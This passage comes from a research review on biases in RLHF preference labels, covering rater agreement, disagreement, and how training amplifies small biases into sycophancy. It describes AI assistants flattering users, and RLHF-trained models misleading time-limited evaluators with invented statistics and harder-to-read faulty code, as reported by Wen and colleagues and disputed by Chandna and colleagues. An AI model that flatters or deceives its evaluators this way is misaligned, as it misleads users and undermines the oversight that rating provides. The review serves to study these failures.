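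They also estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The small penalty for factual errors may reflect missed errors as much as indifference to accuracy. The estimate used errors that crowdworkers had marked, and crowdworkers evidently miss most factual errors, which then can't affect their scores.

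Overall scores matched an answer's errors more closely when raters had just checked the answer for errors than when they had only rated its quality. Asking raters to make specific checks before they give a preference might lead them to weigh accuracy more heavily, although some of these raters may only have wanted their score to match the boxes they had ticked.

### Persuasion without flattery

None of those answers sided with a user who was wrong. To test answers that did, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, an existing set of questions, and from a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. In each test, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. Five crowdworkers judged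 each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw the prompt and both answers, and had to choose the better one without looking anything up.

The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but did so less reliably for the harder misconceptions, meaning those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. The easiest group includes the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the claim that the Sun looks yellow from space.

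Unlike in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the rater was not the user, so the false answer agreed with someone else's view. A crowdworker who preferred it probably found it convincing rather than flattering, which makes the experiment mainly a test of whether raters miss errors in persuasive text. Some raters may still have preferred the false answer because it agreed with them, since the misconceptions were common and some of the crowdworkers must have held them too.

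The researchers also deliberately made the comparison hard. They told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 attempts at each false answer, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They didn't select the corrections in a comparable way. The design suits Sharma and colleagues' aim of learning how raters would cope with a very capable but sycophantic assistant, but it doesn't show how often raters fall for the falsehoods that an ordinary assistant produces.

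Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claims that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking and that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. A rater who prefers the answer defending one of these has not clearly made a mistake, and the authors say that some of the claims they classed as misconceptions may turn out to be true. This could explain part of the decline in reliability at the hardest levels.

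### Advice about one's own conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines the reverse case, in which the answer takes the judge's own side. It describes three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that endorsed or disapproved of their actions. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model over eight rounds of live chat. The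 model either endorsed their actions or didn't, depending on their group.

The table gives the effect of the sycophantic reply on each outcome, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
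| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted their source more, and were more inclined to ask it again. The replies also made them surer that they were right and less willing to repair their relationship with the other person. In messages to that person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Quality ratings collected at the end of such conversations would have favoured the sycophantic advice despite these effects.

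Judging from the confidence interval for the quality rating in the live chat, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random participant from the sycophantic group would have given a higher rating than a random participant from the other group about 59% of the time. Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable answer the same share of the time when the answers differed. The two figures measure different things, and people comparing the replies side by side might have shown a stronger or weaker preference, but the experiment suggests an effect of similar size.

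Warmth of tone had no detectable effect on the quality ratings. The earlier ELEPHANT comparison found nearly the opposite pattern in existing labels, where preferred answers were warmer and more tactful but no more likely to accept the user's framing. The results may differ partly because the answers in those datasets seldom gave raters a choice as stark as full endorsement or disapproval of something they had done.

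Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as tacit approval. The results therefore can't show whether people reward endorsement or punish criticism. Also, nobody established who had been at fault in the situations discussed in the live chat. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a model that endorsed them was giving sound advice.

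People may prefer an answer that agrees with them because they think it is right, rather than because they enjoy the agreement. Someone who sincerely believes that they behaved well has reason to think that an adviser who says otherwise has misjudged the situation. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that at least some of them took agreement as evidence of good judgement. The reward model would learn to favour agreement in either case, but warning raters against flattery would probably have little effect on those who don't recognise an answer as flattering.

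### Judging answers against the clock

Paid raters usually have limited time for each judgement. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people with such limits misjudged answers, and whether RLHF made answers harder to judge.

The first task used questions about long passages, each with two possible answers. A model chose one answer and argued for it. Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged 250 questions without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.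 Both groups were paid more for correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one that imitated people's judgements on this kind of task and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests. The right-hand columns show how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

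| Task and reward | Judgements wrong, before RLHF | After | Wrong answers accepted, before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time on these questions, so the evaluators were only a little better than chance before RLHF, and worse than chance after RLHF with the task-specific reward model. The time limit must explain some of their errors, since the passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Wen and colleagues had no group with more time, so they can't say how many errors extra time would have prevented. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain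 the increase in errors.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, so lack of effort doesn't explain the rise in errors. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in every setting, so the rise wasn't due to a few gullible people.

After RLHF, the model's answers more often passed the checks that people had time to make. Before RLHF, its arguments sometimes started by supporting option A and ended by supporting option B, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. Faulty programs became harder to read, so the students relied on running a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. These people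 were trying to find errors and failed, although some also relied on cues such as quotations and numbers.

### The dispute over the training setup

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so they had no way to check whether an answer was correct. Since the assistant couldn't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, persuasive writing was the main way left to earn a higher score. In the programming task, about a third of the prompts were also cut short.

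A rerun of the question-answering experiment used the Arena reward model, gave both models the full passages, and switched to the newer Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near chance in the original experiment. With the newer model but without the full passages, accuracy again hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward went up. The rerun didn't cover the other two settings.

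The original paper's first author replied that some of the training data came from an earlier study, whose human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in deciding what was true, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction.

The criticism badly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading assistants, at least for question answering, but it affects the evidence about raters much less. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and the evaluators in that study had the passages. Given three minutes, they accepted between 41 and 70% of the wrong answers, and they accepted more when the model had been trained with a reward model that couldn't check answers. A rater who lacks the source, the expertise or the time to check an answer is in much the same position as that reward model.

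### Raters with an AI assistant

If raters miss errors because checking takes too long, a tool that does some of the checking might help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Participants from Prolific, whom DeepMind had selected for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, used the web to judge whether each sentence was accurate. An AI model with web search also judged the sentences, producing quotations, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score that the researchers could show to people.

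Working alone, the typical participant agreed with high-quality human labels 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among those who judged the same sentence reached 80.6%, and the AI model reached 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI model was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

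The researchers then gave people ten forms of help with the sentences that the model found hard. Search results and quotations improved their judgements when the model was right without harming them when it was wrong, and brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. Showing the model's verdict and confidence, which people can follow without checking, made them rely on the model too much.

As participants gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the assistance that pointed to a conclusion made their judgements worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the assistance to the people using it. This is a particular concern for paid raters, who may do the same work for months.

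Better fact-checking also wouldn't guarantee better preference labels. The participants only judged whether a sentence was accurate. A rater choosing between whole answers could notice a factual error in one and still prefer that answer because it is friendlier or more useful in other ways.

### Which mechanism, and whose judgement

| Experiment | People judging | Whose belief or conduct was at issue | Means of checking | Mechanism it mainly tests |
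|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Prolific crowdworkers | Nobody's | The web, in under three minutes a pair | Relying on confidence as a cue |
| Sharma and colleagues | Screened crowdworkers | A stranger's | None | Missing errors |
| Cheng and colleagues | Members of the US public | Their own, real or imagined | None needed | Liking agreement |
| Wen and colleagues | Freelancers and students | Nobody's | Passage or test programs, with a time limit | Missing errors |
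| Jain and colleagues | Prolific crowdworkers | Nobody's | The web, with or without AI help | Missing errors, and relying on an AI's verdict |

No experiment in the table varies length alone. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive, but this was a correlation, and longer answers may have been more complete. Their cautious answers were also shorter, so part of the apparent penalty for caution could be a penalty for brevity. The evidence that raters use length as a cue is therefore weaker than the evidence about confidence. Wu and Aji found that answers with factual errors were sometimes rated above very short ones, which slightly supports the idea that raters use length as a cue, though very short answers may have other faults.

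Sharma's crowdworkers did the work most like that of paid raters. After passing a screening test for evaluating model answers, they chose between two answers, whereas the participants in the other experiments scored or classified answers individually. Real raters may be free to look things up, which would make them more reliable. But Wen's evaluators earned a bonus for being right, and raters whose pay doesn't depend on accuracy may take less care.

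None of these experiments studied the professional workforces that Lambert describes, which have long instructions and specialist knowledge. Wen and colleagues recruited people with relevant experience, but didn't compare them with anyone more or less skilled. Experts would presumably catch more errors within their own field, but it is harder to guess whether they would also be less impressed by a confident tone.

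Cheng's participants resemble the users of a deployed assistant more than its paid raters. They are a reasonable guide to what would happen if a developer trained on ratings from people who had asked for advice about their own lives, but a weaker guide to how a crowdworker would compare answers about a stranger's quarrel. The HH-RLHF raters fall in between, because they wrote their own prompts but had no particular reason to bring up anything that mattered to them.

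Showing the same pairs of answers to people who had stated the belief and people who hadn't would make it easier to measure the difference between liking agreement and missing errors. If both groups chose the false answer equally often, the cause would be persuasion. If the believers chose it more often, the difference would measure how much agreement with their own views adds, whether because they enjoy it or because it makes the answer seem more likely to be true.

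## Rater error and disagreement

Two people who compare the same pair of answers usually agree on the better one 70–80% of the time. When they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, they may want different things from an assistant, or they may have had no real preference but had to pick an answer. These cases all count the same in an agreement rate, so finding out how much of a preference dataset is error requires other evidence.

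### How often raters agree

Most of the older figures on rater agreement come from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with each other 72% of the time, and the project's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The paper that introduced InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors whose labels trained the model and 77.3% among a second group who produced no training data. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), OpenAI had picked the first group with a screening test that favoured people whose labels matched the researchers'. The second group took no such test, so screening can't explain this level of agreement. HH-RLHF has only one rater per comparison, so rater agreement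 can't be calculated from its labels.

Recent agreement rates fall in the same range, even for experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed most on law and least on the arts and daily life. Agreement was nearly 80% on 300 samples in *TaP* (2025) and about 80% on legal answers in *LegalRewardBench* (2026), where raters followed a written rubric. The legal figure comes from only 5% of 1,331 pairs, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

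### What an agreement rate of 73% means

Two raters who guessed would agree half the time, so 73% is a little less than halfway from guessing to perfect agreement. It doesn't mean that 27% of labels are wrong. Suppose that in every comparison 84% of raters would pick answer A and 16% would pick B. The chance that two of them agree is

0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

If raters agree 73% of the time and one answer in each comparison is always better, only 16% of the labels could be mistakes. Raters would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and chose at random on the other 54%. More careful rating would help in the first case, but it may not in the second, because the comparisons that split raters may have no better answer.

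Combining votes doesn't show whether raters disagree because of error or taste. In the summarisation project, a single rater matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters matched it 77% of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, picked the better summary 83% of the time and made independent mistakes, the rates would be 72% for a single rater and 78% for the majority. Random error therefore explains the improvement well, but a taste shared by 83% of people would explain it equally well, because the arithmetic is the same.

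High agreement is no proof of good labels either. If every rater always picked the longer answer, they would agree 100% of the time.

A reward model can match raters' labels more often than the raters match each other, because two raters' labels both contain individual quirks, whereas a model can learn the average. Researchers sometimes mistakenly treat the agreement rate as a ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. The research-report study calls its experts' 71.4% agreement rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels. But all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always picked the majority's choice would match every label in the first group and two-thirds of those in the second, or 86% overall.

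### Random errors and biased raters

Suppose raters choose the better of two answers 70% of the time, but a software fault flips 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour the better answer is then

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

With enough labels, this kind of noise can't reverse the order of the two answers, but it does shrink the gap between their scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, and the developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better. The noise can also change how much one trait counts relative to another, because it shrinks large gaps proportionally more than small ones. For example, a 95% preference falls to 77%, which cuts the gap from 2.94 to 1.21.

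Now suppose that 10% of raters always pick the answer that agrees with the user, and the other 90% prefer a truthful correction 55% of the time. The correction wins

0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 0% = 49.5%

One rater in ten has reversed the result. The correction wins 49.5% of the time, but it would have won 54.5% if those raters had tossed coins instead. Collecting more labels would only make the 49.5% estimate more precise. Taking the majority of three raters lowers the correction's share slightly, to 49.3%, whereas in the example with random flips it raises the better answer's share from 62% to 68%.

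Raters' honest mistakes can bias preference data. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when an answer sounded assertive. Buying more labels from them would not remove the resulting bias towards assertive answers.

### Reasons for disagreement

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagreed in two datasets that have several raters for each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five raters each, who scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

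They read 100 comparisons from each dataset where raters diverged and drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. They then labelled 50 new comparisons from each dataset with these causes. A comparison could have more than one cause, so the causes' shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
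| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
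| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word reply. Raters can therefore prefer longer answers on average even when many of them want shorter ones. In another case, raters disagreed because the prompt was ambiguous. It told the models to pretend to be a database server, and one described itself as a server while the other displayed a command prompt.

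Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve individual tastes or unclear prompts, and that most disagreement is not rater error. The first claim has better evidence than the second. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. Most pairs of answers differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a rater clicking at random could easily look like a dispute about length. The causes in the table are reasonable grounds for disagreeing, but finding one in a pair doesn't show that it influenced any rater's choice.

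A label that looks wrong can turn out to be sensible, as happened in the summarisation project. Raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary that the news site had published with it. This surprised the researchers, so they checked 20 out of 143 comparisons in which the raters had favoured the opening sentences most strongly. Thirteen of the published summaries left out a key point, often because it was already in the headline, and ten added information that the article didn't contain. The opening sentences were also 50% longer, but they were still rated slightly higher after an adjustment for length.

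### What reward models do with split votes

Developers who have several labels for a pair usually train on the majority choice, which treats a three-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. To see the effect, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and found that a small score gap between two answers was not a sign that raters had disagreed about them. For Bradley–Terry models, the AUC for identifying strongly contested pairs was 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, both slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

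Training on every rater's label instead of the majority choice gave 0.44 and 0.49. Part of the difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry model describes a disagreement with only one number. If 75% of labels favour answer A, everyone may prefer it slightly, or three-quarters of raters may love it while the rest strongly dislike it. The model assigns the same gap between the two answers' scores in both cases.

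The team's alternative gives each answer a mean score and a variance, so an answer can be popular on average and still divisive. It predicted preferences as well as the standard models did and raised the AUC for contested pairs to 0.62 and 0.58, which is a real improvement but still far from reliable.

On MultiPref, an LLM judge picked a winner about as often in comparisons where raters' preferences diverged (73.8%) as in those where raters largely agreed (73.1%). Replacing human raters with an LLM judge can therefore hide a disagreement without resolving it.

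### When raters disagree with themselves

Asking the same person twice gives a better idea of how much disagreement comes from taste, because someone with stable tastes should make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They repeated only 17 of the 29 preferences that had originally been slight. The sample is tiny, but 68% is no higher than the usual rate of agreement between two different people. If this held more widely, much of the disagreement between raters would come from choices that the same person might not repeat.

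*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) draws on older research into surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have had no opinion and to have made one up because they were asked. Other research suggests that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever is on their mind.

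The team looked for similar behaviour in PRISM by finding 683 cases in which a participant had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model, with an average gap of 35 points. One participant said "Hello" to a model three times, got the same greeting back each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made one up on the spot in 14.

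Some of these participants may have been more consistent than their scores suggest. They rated up to four answers side by side, so a plain greeting could deserve a low score next to a livelier one and a high score next to a refusal. Training labels depend on which answer ranks higher, and someone who uses the slider differently from day to day may still rank answers the same way. The paper's summary figures are also hard to reconcile. It gives an average gap of 23.7 points over all 683 cases, but if only 20% of gaps reached 15 points, those would have to average nearly 60.

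In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The less consistent raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings are skewed in one direction. A simpler explanation is possible, because someone who rates every prompt 100 has a high average and can't be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

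A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" would pass every consistency check. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict on repeated trials 86% of the time, but different judges disagreed on a substantial share of items.

### Differences between raters

Some raters have stable tastes that differ from the majority's. In the Community Alignment dataset, raters as a whole strongly favour lists over prose, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them prefer prose. They fitted a regression in which the weight on each trait could vary between raters, and the weight on this trait varied far more than any other. Fitting that one weight to each rater, using 16 of their conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1 point of AUC.

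Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for personal tastes without specifying a trait. Their reward model combines a set of weights shared by everyone with a separate set for each person. On Community Alignment, removing the personal weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the 200 raters had a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal weights gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The model did detect strong personal tastes that the researchers planted in artificial data, but it could have missed weaker or more complicated differences.

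The two results are compatible if personal differences are real but small compared with the tastes people share. Searching for one known trait also takes much less data than searching thousands of dimensions at once. OpenAI's older figures are consistent with small personal differences too. A reward model for InstructGPT predicted the choices of raters in its training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%.

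Reward models can also pick up differences between groups of raters without being given group labels. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different parts of the same data and compared their predictions on examples that were and weren't in their training data. On Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen examples from raters with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these raters joined in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more of them. Their command of English and choice of topics were much like other raters', so it isn't clear whether education mattered or something else changed between the waves.

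### What people say they want

Developers would have less need to infer raters' preferences from their choices if raters could report them directly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, whose participants completed a survey about their priorities before talking to any model. On average, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100, factual accuracy at 89, and reflecting their values at 54.

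The study then compared these priorities with 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants. People who cared more about an attribute tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. But they didn't favour answers that scored higher on an automatic text measure of the same attribute. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey hadn't mentioned, predicted the ratings at least as well as those text measures did.

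Participants may be sincere in wanting accurate answers, but they can only reward the ones that seem accurate to them, and length or a tidy layout may contribute to that impression. The text measures may also be poor, since counting words can't establish whether an answer is true.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Still, the best use of personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by only 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the average participant improved them by 1.11. Participants had about six conversations each, which was too little data to measure most individual tastes well.

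### Haste, carelessness and AI tools

Little direct evidence exists on how haste affects preference labels, but carelessness is easier to detect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist even among people who pass such checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models raters' behaviour and incentives mathematically, without assuming that they intend to do poor work.

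Strategic voting is a particular risk on public sites such as Arena, where anyone can vote. A supporter of one company might try to recognise its model and always vote for it. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but a model's style can still identify it. In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models had learned to associate the habits of particular models with being preferred, even though the input didn't include the models' names. If a reward model can pick up such habits, a determined voter probably can too. Such votes would have the same effect as those of the 10% of biased raters in the earlier example.

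Raters may also use a chatbot to choose for them. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. They combined keystroke records with a program that classified the text as human or synthetic. The figure is old and concerns writing, where a chatbot saves far more effort than it does when choosing between two buttons. But a click leaves no text to examine, so this cheating would be harder to detect in preference labels. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes rewarding workers only for information in their responses that a language model wouldn't have supplied.

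Raters' secret use of AI could even make a dataset look more reliable. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. A rise in agreement among crowdworkers might therefore mean that they had become more careful, or that more of them were asking the same chatbot. In the second case, the chatbot's biases would be recorded as human preferences.

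In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who openly used language models for fact-checking and specialist knowledge produced better labels than people working alone, especially on questions with objective answers.

### Written instructions

Instructions can reduce disagreement by specifying which qualities matter more. For the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers labelled some examples themselves to find the confusing cases, then wrote guidelines and tried them on a few raters before hiring more. The guidelines listed six qualities, generally in order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post first and accuracy third.

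The guidelines told raters to put essence before accuracy, and one comparison shows the effect. A woman had written a post about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covered most of the post but added that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she hadn't said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. An auditor might record four errors, but those four raters could fairly say that they had followed the guidelines.

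For InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Labels from the two stages may therefore conflict even if every rater followed the instructions.

### The rater-state hypothesis

A rater's judgement might also shift with stress or fatigue. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under prolonged strain may come to reward different things, perhaps including immediate and intense emotional validation. The paper sets out a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but contains no data on raters.

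Its mathematical argument is sound within limits. The effect of mood is random noise that averages out if each rater's mood varies independently around a normal state, but it remains in the average if working conditions push most raters the same way for months. Shared conditions also make raters' errors correlated, so extra labels add less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between raters, 100 labels on a comparison provide about as much information as nine independent labels.

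Nobody knows whether any of this happens. The authors acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and that much less is known about raters who compare ordinary answers. They propose to start by testing the style of publicly available models. Those tests could show that models are unusually quick to validate users, but raters who like validation would produce the same result without being under any strain. Records of when and under what conditions each rater worked would be a much better test.

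### The records an auditor needs

| Record | What an auditor could test | Public datasets that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identities | Whether a few people cause a bias, and how tastes vary | PRISM, Community Alignment |
| Several raters for one comparison | Which comparisons are contested | MultiPref, HelpSteer2, part of Community Alignment |
| The same rater judging the same answers twice | How stable a choice is | PRISM, by accident and for few answers |
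| Raters' backgrounds | Whether groups differ | PRISM, Community Alignment |
| Times of labels | Fatigue, drift and bursts of suspicious votes | Varies |
| Workload, breaks and earlier tasks | Effects of working conditions | Usually none |

Recording which rater gave each label would quickly expose the biased tenth of raters in the earlier example. An ordinary rater there picks the agreeable answer 45% of the time, so the chance of picking it ten times in a row is about 1 in 3,000, and anyone who does so deserves a closer look. Without rater identities, the labels show only a near-even split.

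Researchers disagree about how often datasets record the time of each label. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe timestamps as often available, while Ghafouri and colleagues write that the more widely used datasets lack both timestamps and repeated items. An auditor who had timestamps and saw choices change late in a shift would still need to know that the comparisons hadn't changed too. OpenAI dealt with this in its summarisation project by including the same type of comparison, between its baseline model's summaries and human-written ones, in most batches of work. The raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, which suggests that their standards hadn't drifted.

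Repeating a small sample of comparisons is enough to estimate how often raters change their minds. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two responses were, then saw some pairs again much later with the order reversed. Their scores moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The researchers also mixed in pairs of identical responses, and 46 of 48 judgements of these gave the maximum score. Judging similarity is probably easier than choosing a favourite, so preference labels might well be less consistent. Repeating preference comparisons in reverse order would also reveal raters who favour whichever answer is on the left.

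## How training enlarges a small bias in the labels

Most of the preferences that auditors have found in labels are small, so they can explain markedly sycophantic assistants only if training enlarges them. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when this happens.

### How optimisation reweights answers

RLHF rewards high-scoring answers and penalises the assistant, with a weight τ, for moving away from its base policy. The distribution of answers that best balances the two has a simple form:

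new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β is 1/τ, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation for reward. Many other papers use β for the weight of the penalty, so a large β there means weak optimisation. Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the base policy agrees with it in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a score gap of ln(55/45) = 0.20. Z is the same for both kinds of answer, so it cancels, and optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20 × β). The odds start at 30/70, or 0.43. At β = 1 they rise to 0.43 × 1.22 = 0.52, which means the policy agrees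 in 34% of its answers.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base policy) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

If the base policy had been evenly split, training with β = 1 would have made the assistant agree 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters chose agreement. Stronger optimisation makes the assistant more one-sided than the raters.

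### When a trait grows

Real answers of the same kind don't all get the same score. The general rule, which Shapira and colleagues prove as their first theorem, is that the share of answers with a trait changes by

covariance(trait, exp(β × reward)) / Z

The trait is 1 for an answer that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance is the average of the trait times the weight, minus the average trait times the average weight. It is positive when answers with the trait tend to have larger weights. At β = 1 in the example, the average weight is 0.3 × 1.22 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.067. The covariance is 0.367 − 0.3 × 1.067 = 0.047, and dividing it by 1.067 gives a rise of 4.4 percentage points.

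The same rule would apply to bullet points, length or a confident tone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reason similarly about the hypothetical effects of strain on raters.

When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, and the rule reduces to a comparison of averages:

change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

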